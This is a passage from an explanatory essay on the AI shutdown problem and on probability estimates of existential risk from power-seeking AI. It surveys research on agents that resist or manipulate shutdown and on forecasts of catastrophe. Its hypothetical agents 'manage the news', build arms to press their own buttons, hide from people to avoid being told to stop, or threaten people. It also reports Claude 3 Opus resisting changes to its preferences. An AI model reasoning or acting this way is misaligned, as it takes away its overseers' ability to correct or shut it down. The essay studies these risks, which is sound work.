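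The agent also behaves as if nobody could ever press the button, which leads it to "manage the news". Suppose its task scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, an unpressed button guarantees heads. Its expected score given no press is then 10, so it builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to destructive actions whenever its task goes badly, so that people press the button then.

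Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might stop the agent from managing the news, but that getting it to care about its shutdown machinery would be harder. Armstrong's own version of utility indifference avoids the machinery problem but makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. A decade later, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reinvented utility indifference with a known fix for managing the news, and thought this fully solved the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals. Even if it does, someone still has to make the agent care about the machinery. It is also unclear what "shut down" should mean. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping its cranes at once could endanger people, while taking everything down might keep parts of the agent running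 for days.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is instead to do whatever is best for a human, but which doesn't know how good its planned action would be for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. The payoff is 0 if the robot is switched off.

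Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human knows which case is true and chooses rationally, she will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 points by leaving the switch alone, because her choice gives it information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad.

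The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it is 99 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. But if the human chooses wrongly 5 percent of the time, waiting is worth only 9.4, so the robot does better by ignoring her. Sometimes we want the robot to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But a car that was equally confident and mistaken about what people want would reason in the same way.

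The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, calls its version of this objection the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI programmed to satisfy human preferences that plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is unsure only about which color humans like best. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point about a machine whose goal is to maximize people's internal satisfaction. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist people who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging them. Once an agent has learned everything it thinks people can teach it, their protests no longer give it a reason to stop.

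The objection concerns the theorem's application, not its validity. Designers would have to make the agent uncertain about the right things, and the possibilities it considers would have to include what people really want. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that human override hinders an agent with a settled goal, describes this kind of uncertainty as the strongest reply to its own argument. But the reply requires the uncertainty to be well founded and the agent to have a correct model of the humans it learns from, and meeting those conditions is a large part of the designer's task.

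### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues considered only agents that maximize expected utility. Thornley proved more general results in *The shutdown problem* (2024). In his model, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. It will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The proof requires six conditions, which use "lottery" to mean a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

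| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Option set independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else it could choose. |
| Backward induction | The agent thinks at least one step ahead about what it would then do. |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | Other things equal, the agent does not care whether it tried to tamper with the button. |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it does not mind moving probability from one to the other. |
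| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. |
| Better chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y. |

The agent would leave the button alone if it had no preference about whether it was pressed, but Thornley's second theorem shows that this is unlikely for a useful agent with complete preferences. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts before it shuts down, either early or late, and prefers more facts to fewer when two runs have the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four facts to the short run with three. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it will have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of short and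 long runs. A third theorem shows that more patient agents, meaning those willing to give up more now for later gains, will sacrifice more to control the button later.

None of this proves that corrigibility is impossible. To be sure that an agent won't tamper with its shutdown button, developers must make it violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley therefore looked for a condition that a useful agent could do without, much as Lakatos advised mathematicians to look for the faulty step. An agent without backward induction could not think even one step ahead. Developers might train an agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that they could be confident the dislike was general and strong enough. He decided to explore agents that violate completeness.

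### Incomplete preferences and their cost

Thornley's proposed agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers discovering five facts to four whether shutdown comes early or late, but it has a preferential gap between every short run and every long run. An extra fact or two does not close the gap, so the agent has no reason to spend resources to lengthen or shorten its run. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* arrives at incomplete preferences by starting from the behavior we want. A safe agent should refuse to spend resources either on getting the button pressed or on keeping it unpressed, and no single ranking of the two outcomes fits both refusals.

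A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* pointed out that the agent also needs a rule for choosing between options when it prefers neither, and that only some rules keep it safe. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, have trained agents to choose at random between the available game lengths. As Thorstad describes the experiment, the agents moved around a small grid collecting coins and could press a button that made the game longer. They learned to score nearly as high as possible on both neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when an agent is equally likely to choose each available length. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length.

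Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness misses a loss of performance. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An ordinary agent presses the button that makes the game long and collects 100. The neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 50.5 on average, but it still gets the maximum usefulness score because it always does as well as it can for the length of the game. Adding coins to the long game increases the loss without limit. Thorstad compares the agent to a man who reasons that he will be better off not having paid his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that paying affects whether he goes to jail.

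Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Some loss of usefulness is unavoidable, since an agent that extended its own life whenever it could gain by doing so would be the kind of agent Thornley wants to avoid. The loss matters less when people control how long an agent runs, because they can choose not to press the button. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how much the agent would resist shutdown without this training, and Thorstad thinks there is little evidence on that.

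### Preferences before and after a request

Thorstad also argues that Thornley's first theorem leaves out an important part of the situation, which is how a request can change an agent's preferences. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, its unconditional preference is to eat it. Conditional on being told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it, and does. Nobody in Thornley's model asks the agent to do anything, so the theorem concerns only unconditional preferences.

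A request to stop could change the agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on would have bad results, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about human wishes may also prefer a history in which it obeys the request over one in which it ignores it. Such an agent violates the condition that it must not care about tampering. In the shutdown experiments, clearer instructions removed most of the resistance, which is consistent with this account.

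Thornley's doubts about training apply to this agent too, but Thorstad thinks they show less than they seem to. He gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but won't eat him. Developers may well fail to build an agent that always does what they want, but it would be a much worse failure to build one that would cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically told it to stop.

The distinction explains why an agent would obey a request better than it explains why the agent would let people make one. A clever dog that wanted its disgusting snack could stay behind a hedge until it had finished. Similarly, an agent that wants to continue *unless* somebody asks it to stop has a reason to keep people from asking, and Thorstad's own statement of the shutdown problem rules out such interference. His extended model doesn't test this case, because the human has a chance to speak before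 the agent can touch the button. An agent that cared enough about people's wishes would not hide from them, but it would have to care about wishes that nobody had yet expressed.

### Agents that want to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the AI's goal. People could keep the shutdown button in a safe that the AI could open on its own only by cracking the codes, and offer it access in exchange for completing tasks. If the AI became good enough at hacking to be dangerous, it would use that skill to open the safe and switch itself off.

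This design gives up the requirement that an agent not try to cause its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues included that requirement because an agent that can't reach its shutdown button might threaten people until they press it. Goldstein and Robinson's safe helps only if the AI finds it easier to open the safe than to frighten its owners. Thorstad also drops the requirement from his version of the problem, because he does not assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

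*The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how regulators should treat shutdown, reports two newer designs. Vincent Conitzer proposes an agent whose primary goal is to be switched off. Benavoli and colleagues propose one that ranks obeying shutdown so far above its task that no success at the task could outweigh it. Their design still needs surrounding systems that can cope when the agent stops. *The Law of Stop* recommends that regulators rely on permissions and external controls that work without the agent's cooperation.

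### The error in Harms's formula

Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, addressed more than the shutdown button. In *CAST*, short for "corrigibility as singular target", Harms (2024) proposed making corrigibility an AI's only top-level goal, so that no other goal would give it a reason to resist correction. He hoped that an almost corrigible AI would help people correct its remaining faults. He also offered a formula for an AI to maximize. It measures a person's power by how much better the world turns out, according to a set of values, when the person's actions express those values than when they express others.

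A simplified version shows what went wrong. Assume that a person's action reveals one set of values exactly, and that the AI fully controls the outcome. The AI's policy f has two inputs, the person's actual values and the values that the action expresses. The formula draws two sets of values at random, v and w, and takes the average of

v(f(w, v)) − v(f(w, w))

In both terms, the person's actual values are w, and v scores the outcome. The action expresses v in the first term and w in the second.

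Suppose there are only two possible sets of values, A and B, each equally likely. By A's standards, a world made to suit A is worth 1, a world made to suit B is worth 0, and a ruined world is worth −100. By B's standards, the first two scores are swapped. An obedient AI always produces the world that the person's action specifies. A ruinous AI ruins the world when the action matches the person's actual values, and otherwise produces the world that the action specifies.

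| Scoring values (v) | Actual values (w) | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 − 1 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| B | B | 1 − 1 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| A | B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−100) = 101 |
| B | A | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−100) = 101 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 50.5 |

When v and w are the same, the two terms cancel, so these draws contribute zero to the AI's score whatever the AI does in them. When v and w differ, the formula subtracts the value of the world that the AI produces when action and values match, so the AI scores higher by making that world worse. In real use, people's actions normally do match their values, so the formula rewards the AI for making the world worse once it is deployed.

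Harms found the error himself while working on a small example, and reported it in November 2025, about 17 months after he published the formula. He had reasoned that in the subtracted term the AI would have no information about v, so it could not aim to make things bad by v's standards. He also thought that disobeying the action would lower its score in the first term. He had overlooked that the AI could compare its two inputs and, whenever they agreed, ruin the world by the standards of almost any likely values. None of the other researchers who read his work seemed to have noticed the error, although few people had examined the mathematics, and as far as he knew nobody else at MIRI had checked it seriously.

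He considered deleting the subtracted term. The AI would then gain nothing from ruin, but he worried that it might gather power for itself while a person's wishes were unclear. He decided to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale. He still thinks that corrigibility is a more promising target than human values, because developers are more likely to recover from a near miss. But he has become more pessimistic about improving an almost corrigible AI step by step. A small change to a mind may greatly change how corrigible it is, and developers may fix every fault they can see long before the AI is safe, because removing a symptom does not necessarily fix its cause.

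The counterexample applies to the formula but not to the idea of a single target, since developers could train for corrigibility without a formula. Harms himself had written in 2024 that the formula almost certainly didn't capture what he meant by "corrigibility". But nobody has shown that the idea works either. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms said that essentially no experiments had followed his proposal. The episode also shows that the absence of known flaws can be weak evidence for a design when hardly anyone has looked for them.

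### How much the failures prove

In two online supplements to their 2025 book, *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* and *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that corrigibility is hard. MIRI held workshops on the shutdown problem with mathematicians, including a gold medalist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but "nobody came up with a really good idea." Yudkowsky and Soares see these failures as a warning about real systems, by analogy with a student who can't work out how a perfect ball rolls down a frictionless slope and so will do no better with a real ball on a rough one.

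Yudkowsky and Soares also explain the failures by arguing that corrigibility is "anti-natural". Solving difficult problems means finding ways around obstacles, and the programmers' safeguards are obstacles too. Developers can try to train an exception for programmers, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be fragile. They also expect goal misgeneralization to affect training for corrigibility. Harms takes the pull away from corrigibility seriously but does not know whether it is stronger than the tendency of an almost corrigible AI to accept improvement.

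To judge whether failed attempts show that corrigibility is hard, we need to know how many of them were independent. Thornley lists 12 earlier papers on the shutdown problem, not all of which propose a design. Armstrong wrote or co-wrote at least three of them, and several other researchers appear more than once. MIRI organized the workshops, published the 2015 paper with Armstrong, and employs Harms, who did his research independently but names Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, another author of the 2015 paper, among his influences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley and Thornley at Oxford changed important assumptions, but both started from the problem as Soares and colleagues posed it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that people have not exhausted the subject and have put far less effort into it than into string theory.

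Shared assumptions make repeated failures less informative. Suppose each serious attempt has a 30 percent chance of success if the problem is fairly easy and a 2 percent chance if it is very hard. Six independent failures are then about 7.5 times as likely if the problem is very hard (0.98^6 ≈ 0.89, compared with 0.7^6 ≈ 0.12). But if all six attempts share an assumption that makes them succeed or fail together, they count as one attempt, and the ratio is only 1.4.

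The most important shared assumption is that the agent maximizes expected utility. One commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objected that the 2015 paper considers only such agents and gives weak reasons for doing so. Another thought that justifying the book's confidence would take something like 20 papers, each weakening the assumptions and mapping the ways around its impossibility results. A defender replied that expected utility is the best theory of rational agents we have. Critics answered that people, animals, companies and language models all routinely depart from it. The best available theory can still describe a particular kind of machine poorly, and the arguments that advanced AI must fit this theory also have gaps.

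The claim that every design has failed is also too strong. The off-switch game gives the right result when the robot is suitably uncertain and the human is competent, and incomplete preferences have worked in small grids with some loss of performance. As far as the record shows, nobody has found a design that meets all the requirements in any capable agent with little loss of performance. That is good reason not to assume that a solution will be found in time, but it is much weaker evidence that no solution exists or that finding one would take decades.

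Current AI systems provide some evidence, but the two sides interpret it differently. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2024 experiment in which the model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, as they had long predicted. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* replied that a later study had found similarly capable models that did not behave this way, so intelligence alone was not the cause. The same commenter complained that MIRI's supporters count resistance as confirmation but dismiss compliance by saying that today's models are too stupid. Another commenter suggested that a model that recognizes a test may comply for strategic reasons. That is possible, but if the original experiment is evidence for MIRI's view, the later study must be at least some evidence against it.

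People use "hard" for quite different predictions. One participant in the same discussion expected corrigibility to require more training over time, but probably not a prohibitive amount. In their very rough model, the necessary corrigibility training doubles whenever the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles, while total training grows by a factor of 1.5. After ten doublings, the share of training devoted to corrigibility would be (2/1.5)^10, or about 18, times as large. That could be manageable if the share starts well below one percent. The commenter still saw at least a 15 percent chance that corrigibility would get much worse by the time AI had made the economy ten times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares instead think companies are unlikely to produce any corrigibility that survives the transition to superintelligence. Failed designs on paper are some evidence for their prediction,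 but very little evidence about how fast the necessary training will grow.

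## Putting probabilities on the premises

Probabilities can reveal a disagreement that a word like "hard" hides. For this reason, the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy asked for numbers when it had experts review Carlsmith's six-premise argument about power-seeking AI. It explained in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that it preferred even rough probabilities to words like "plausible".

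### From six premises to one number

Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy when he wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and in April 2021 he gave his own probabilities for its six premises. Each figure after the first is a conditional probability, meaning the probability that a premise is true if the earlier ones are. The probability that two premises are both true is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. In the same way, multiplying all six figures gives the probability that all six premises are true.

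| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful AI agents are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some misaligned ones seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 13.5% |
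| 5. This leads to humanity's full disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

For premise 4, Carlsmith counted power-seeking as high-impact if it caused more than $1 trillion of damage in total, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He gave premise 5 a probability of only 40 percent because a disaster that large still falls far short of disempowering everyone.

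He warned readers not to put much weight on the result. When he tried low and high figures for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. The report still contains the original six figures, so readers can't tell which premises he had come to find more likely. Moderate increases in just two premises could explain a change of that size, since raising premises 3 and 5 from 40 to 56 percent would nearly double the overall probability.

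Carlsmith kept the same six premises in the 2025 version, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, which he wrote for an Oxford University Press collection. Thorstad used this version.

### How far the reviewers disagreed

Carlsmith published the estimates of twelve reviewers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The group included philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters.

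| Reviewer | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 | One reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | over 77% | Society will respond badly even if it gets warnings. |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | Powerful agents may arrive around 2030. |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | Asking how to avoid catastrophe, not how to reach safety, makes the risk look too small. |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | People may give AI systems power voluntarily. |
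| Neel Nanda | 9% | The report pays too little attention to biases in decisions about deployment. |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | High-impact failures are somewhat easier to avoid. |
| David Wallace | 2% | Building such agents may require understanding their goals. |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Early warnings will probably lead people to fix the problem. |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | People can correct misbehaving systems fairly easily. |
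| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | It may be easy to select for agents that do not seek power. |
| Anonymous computer scientist | under 0.001% | The chance of disempowerment is far below 1 percent. |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | Permanent disempowerment is very unlikely. |

The two middle estimates, 2 and 3.5 percent, are not far from Carlsmith's, but the highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so their middle estimates may not match those of a wider group of experts.

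We can find out which premises matter most by replacing Carlsmith's probabilities, one at a time, with the reviewers' lowest and highest. The next table leaves out Soares, who merged several premises, and the anonymous computer scientist, who gave some answers only as bounds.

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Reviewers' range | Carlsmith's total with only this figure changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 10% to 90% | 0.8% to 7.1% |
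| 2. Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 1.3% to 5.8% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 0.01% to 10.3% |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 65% | 10% to 95% | 0.8% to 7.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 0.06% to 12.2% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 2.7% to 5.3% |

The reviewers' totals differ mainly because of premises 3 and 5. Thorstad gave the lowest figure for both, and if he accepted Carlsmith's 40 percent for each, his total would rise from 0.00002 percent to about 0.7 percent. Less extreme reviewers also disagreed most about these two premises. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to a total about 108 times Garfinkel's. Premise 3 contributes a factor of 5 to that difference, premise 5 a factor of 3.2, premise 1 a factor of 2.6, and the other three premises together another 2.6.

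The table also shows that one doubtful premise can bring the estimated risk close to zero, but confidence in a single premise can't raise it very far. Anyone defending an estimate like Lifland's 30 percent has to be fairly confident in every premise.

AI has advanced quickly since 2021, so a reader today might treat premise 1 as almost certain. If nothing else changed, this would raise Carlsmith's total to 7.9 percent, Garfinkel's to about 1.4 percent and Wallace's to about 17 percent. But the other figures should probably change too. Carlsmith was hopeful about premise 3 partly because researchers might have 50 years to make progress on alignment, and they have less time if powerful agents arrive early.

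### The superforecasters' figures

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Carlsmith (2023) reported their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Their medians for the first three premises (80, 90 and 58 percent) were higher than his own estimates, and their medians for the last three (25, 5 and 40 percent) were much lower. Their median for the whole argument was 1 percent.

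Multiplying their six medians gives only 0.2 percent. This can happen without anyone making an error, because the median of several people's totals need not equal the product of their median answers. Suppose three people judge an argument with two premises. One gives 90 and 40 percent, another 40 and 90, and the third 40 and 40. The median for each premise is 40 percent, so the product of the medians is 16 percent. But multiplying each person's own answers gives totals of 36, 36 and 16 percent, with a median of 36 percent. A group's estimate should therefore come from its members' totals, since the product of the medians may be a figure nobody in the group believes.

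Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also regarded premise 6 as largely an ethical question, on which skill at forecasting counts for less. The disagreement over premise 6 explains only a small part of the gap, since using Carlsmith's 95 percent for that premise raises the product of the medians from 0.2 to about 0.5 percent.

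### The dispute over long chains

Critics of this method think splitting a claim into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith accepted that he might have made it in his own figures, and described two ways it can happen.

People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each extra premise lowers the overall probability. A commenter on the reviews imagined adding premises that are almost certainly true, such as that the universe's vacuum has not collapsed. If we are too modest to give any of them more than 99 percent, ten of them lower the overall probability by almost a tenth (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). At 95 percent each, they would lower it by 40 percent.

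People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when estimating a later one. Suppose society is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. If it is careful, there is a 30 percent chance of a high-impact failure, and a 10 percent chance that such a failure ends in disempowerment. If it is careless, the chances are 90 and 70 percent. Multiplying the averages, 60 and 40 percent, gives 24 percent, which is too low because a high-impact failure is evidence that society is careless. After such a failure, the chance that society is careless is 75 percent, which makes the chance of disempowerment 55 percent instead of 40. The correct total is 0.6 × 0.55, or 33 percent.

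Thorstad's unconditional version of the premises can lead readers to make the opposite mistake and count one doubt twice. Suppose a reader gives a 65 percent probability to powerful agents being possible, and 13.5 percent to people building them and the agents seeking power. The second figure already accounts for the chance that such agents are impossible, so multiplying the two gives a result that is too low, 8.8 percent.

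Two reviewers noticed that multiplying their premise probabilities gave a lower figure than their overall judgement. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44 percent, but he gave 65 percent overall, partly because he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. Garfinkel's figures implied only 0.4 percent, which surprised him because he would have predicted a couple of percent. He thought the long chain might have biased him downward even if the argument does need all its steps. Soares merged the last premises, leaving three, and gave them 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but thought that number much too low.

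Carlsmith answered that using fewer steps has its own danger. Someone who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook how many things have to happen first, and some events do require many things to happen. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. He also restated it as a series of ways things could go well, and again got about a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. He admitted that these checks were weak, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

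A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that presented the report, raised a different objection. A 5 percent estimate means being 95 percent sure that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to the reader like a lot of confidence about something so uncertain. The arithmetic is right, but doubt about each step of an argument does not justify even odds on its conclusion. For six premises to yield 50 percent, they would need probabilities of about 89 percent each on average, and few people who are deeply uncertain about AI would rate them that high.

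The critics are right that the method can produce a number that is too low, and Garfinkel's surprise suggests the error could be as large as a factor of five. But a direct estimate can be biased too, so a gap between the two estimates does not show which is wrong. The gap is a reason to recheck the premises and ask which probability looks too low, assuming all the earlier premises are true.

### Other routes to the same outcome

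Even accurate probabilities for the six premises would not give the total probability of a catastrophe, because one could happen while some of the premises were false. For example, scientists might build a dangerous agent out of curiosity, without the incentives in premise 2. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit his premises exactly. He left out scenarios that do not center on misaligned power-seeking, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people.

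In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that multiplying factors such as capability, autonomy and access together in a single calculation would hide important differences between the routes by which AI could eliminate humanity. An AI system might need a lot of autonomy to escape human control, but a malicious person could do severe harm with a system that has very little. A safeguard that blocks one route may not block another. They examine each route separately and decline to give a probability of extinction.

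If the routes are independent, we can combine their risks by multiplying the chances of avoiding each one. With a 5.1 percent risk from misaligned agents and a 3 percent risk from misuse, the chance of avoiding both is 0.949 × 0.97, or about 92 percent, so the combined risk is about 8 percent. The routes are probably not independent in practice, because a careless society would be more exposed to both.

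*We made a map of the Doom Debate*, from a 2026 research project, uses a tree of scenarios instead. The branches at each level exclude one another, and each has a likelihood and a chance of doom if it happens. Suppose there are three branches, with likelihoods of 50, 30 and 20 percent and chances of doom of 1, 10 and 40 percent. The total risk is 0.5 + 3 + 8, or 11.5 percent. A tree can include many routes to disaster, but somebody has to estimate every branch, and the branches have to cover everything that might happen.

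### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question around and ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They describe four possibilities:

1. **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
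4. **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that want to destroy us.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5^4, or 6.25 percent. A pessimist who gives each story 10 percent gets 0.9^4, or about 66 percent, while an optimist who gives each 90 percent gets 0.1^4, or 0.01 percent. Cappelen and colleagues think that the difficulties facing each story make the optimist's figures unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5 percent. They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 percent chance must still be at least 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight will succeed to keep the risk at or below 5 percent.

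We can't compare these figures directly with Carlsmith's because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years instead of the period to 2070, and count a permanent loss of human autonomy as destruction.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, notes that most discussions assume humanity will survive and then look for threats, whereas this method assumes that powerful AI will destroy us and looks for ways we could survive. But the method still multiplies several probabilities, so the result depends on how many stories we use. If we merge the four stories into two, a plateau or successful control, and give each a one-half chance, the risk is 25 percent. With five stories, each with the same chance, it is about 3 percent. This is the same problem that arose with the random line across a circle.

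In a published reply, Leonard Dung argued that the two methods err in opposite directions. A list of survival stories may leave out a way to survive. Dung's example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, most of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Leaving out a story makes the estimated risk too high, so he treated the result as an upper bound. An argument like Carlsmith's may leave out a way to be destroyed, so he treated its result as a lower bound. He recommended using both methods together. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be wrong. For example, nobody can consistently accept both Carlsmith's revised figure of over 10 percent by 2070 and a 6.25 percent risk over thousands of years, if both figures count the same outcomes.

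This test can reveal an inconsistency, but passing it does not show that either number is right. The figures are bounds only if the probabilities used to calculate them are accurate. Someone who greatly overestimates the difficulty of alignment could get a "lower bound" far above the true risk.

In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted that their figure is in principle an upper bound, and they were happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story. They doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much. If you estimate whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, you may miss a reason, but your estimate will probably still be good. The comparison is flawed because people know the common reasons from seeing many guests miss parties, while nobody has seen a civilization survive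 superintelligence or fail to.

Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, also objected to the inputs. Much like Thorstad, he argued that conflict between AI systems and people need not end in humanity's destruction. Cappelen and colleagues replied that they had never claimed to show that alignment would fail, and that each consideration only had to lower its chance of success by a few percentage points. The risk estimate depends heavily on the size of those reductions. If every story has a one-half chance, raising only alignment's chance to 90 percent cuts the risk from 6.25 to 1.25 percent.

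### Doubt about the whole framing

A person can also doubt that either list of steps describes the future well. Carlsmith had this doubt about his own argument, which seemed to him "a very specific way things could go". He suspected that such visions are usually wrong, often in ways their authors never considered. He also worried that he mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues who were already concerned about it. He tried to allow for both problems in his figures, but found this difficult.

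Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, raises a similar difficulty for the survival stories. He distinguishes risk, which we can express as a probability, from two kinds of uncertainty that affect any such estimate. Roughly, state-space uncertainty is doubt about whether we have thought of all the relevant possibilities, and option uncertainty is doubt about what our available actions would lead to.

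Doubt about an argument moves your risk estimate towards what you would believe without it, which can raise the estimate or lower it. Suppose you have 80 percent confidence in an argument that implies a 5.1 percent risk. If you would otherwise put the risk at 1 percent, your overall estimate is 0.8 × 5.1 + 0.2 × 1, or about 4.3 percent. If you would otherwise put it at 30 percent, your overall estimate is about 10.1 percent. People also disagree about what to believe without the argument.

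### An attempt to bring two sides together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tested whether long discussion would reduce this disagreement. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and in video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

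The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

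The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, which evaluates AI models, or a similar organization would find that a model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

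The two sides agreed on more than a reader would expect from their headline numbers. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of a severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. They differed mainly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

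The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future. One reader of the results suggested that this difference might simply reflect the positions the groups had to defend. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, but anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain how it would come about. Another reader answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with strong forecasting records should count heavily against it.

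The failure to persuade is some evidence that the arguments were weak, but the organizers recruited people for their strong disagreement, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. With 11 people on each side, the study can't show how a typical reader would respond.

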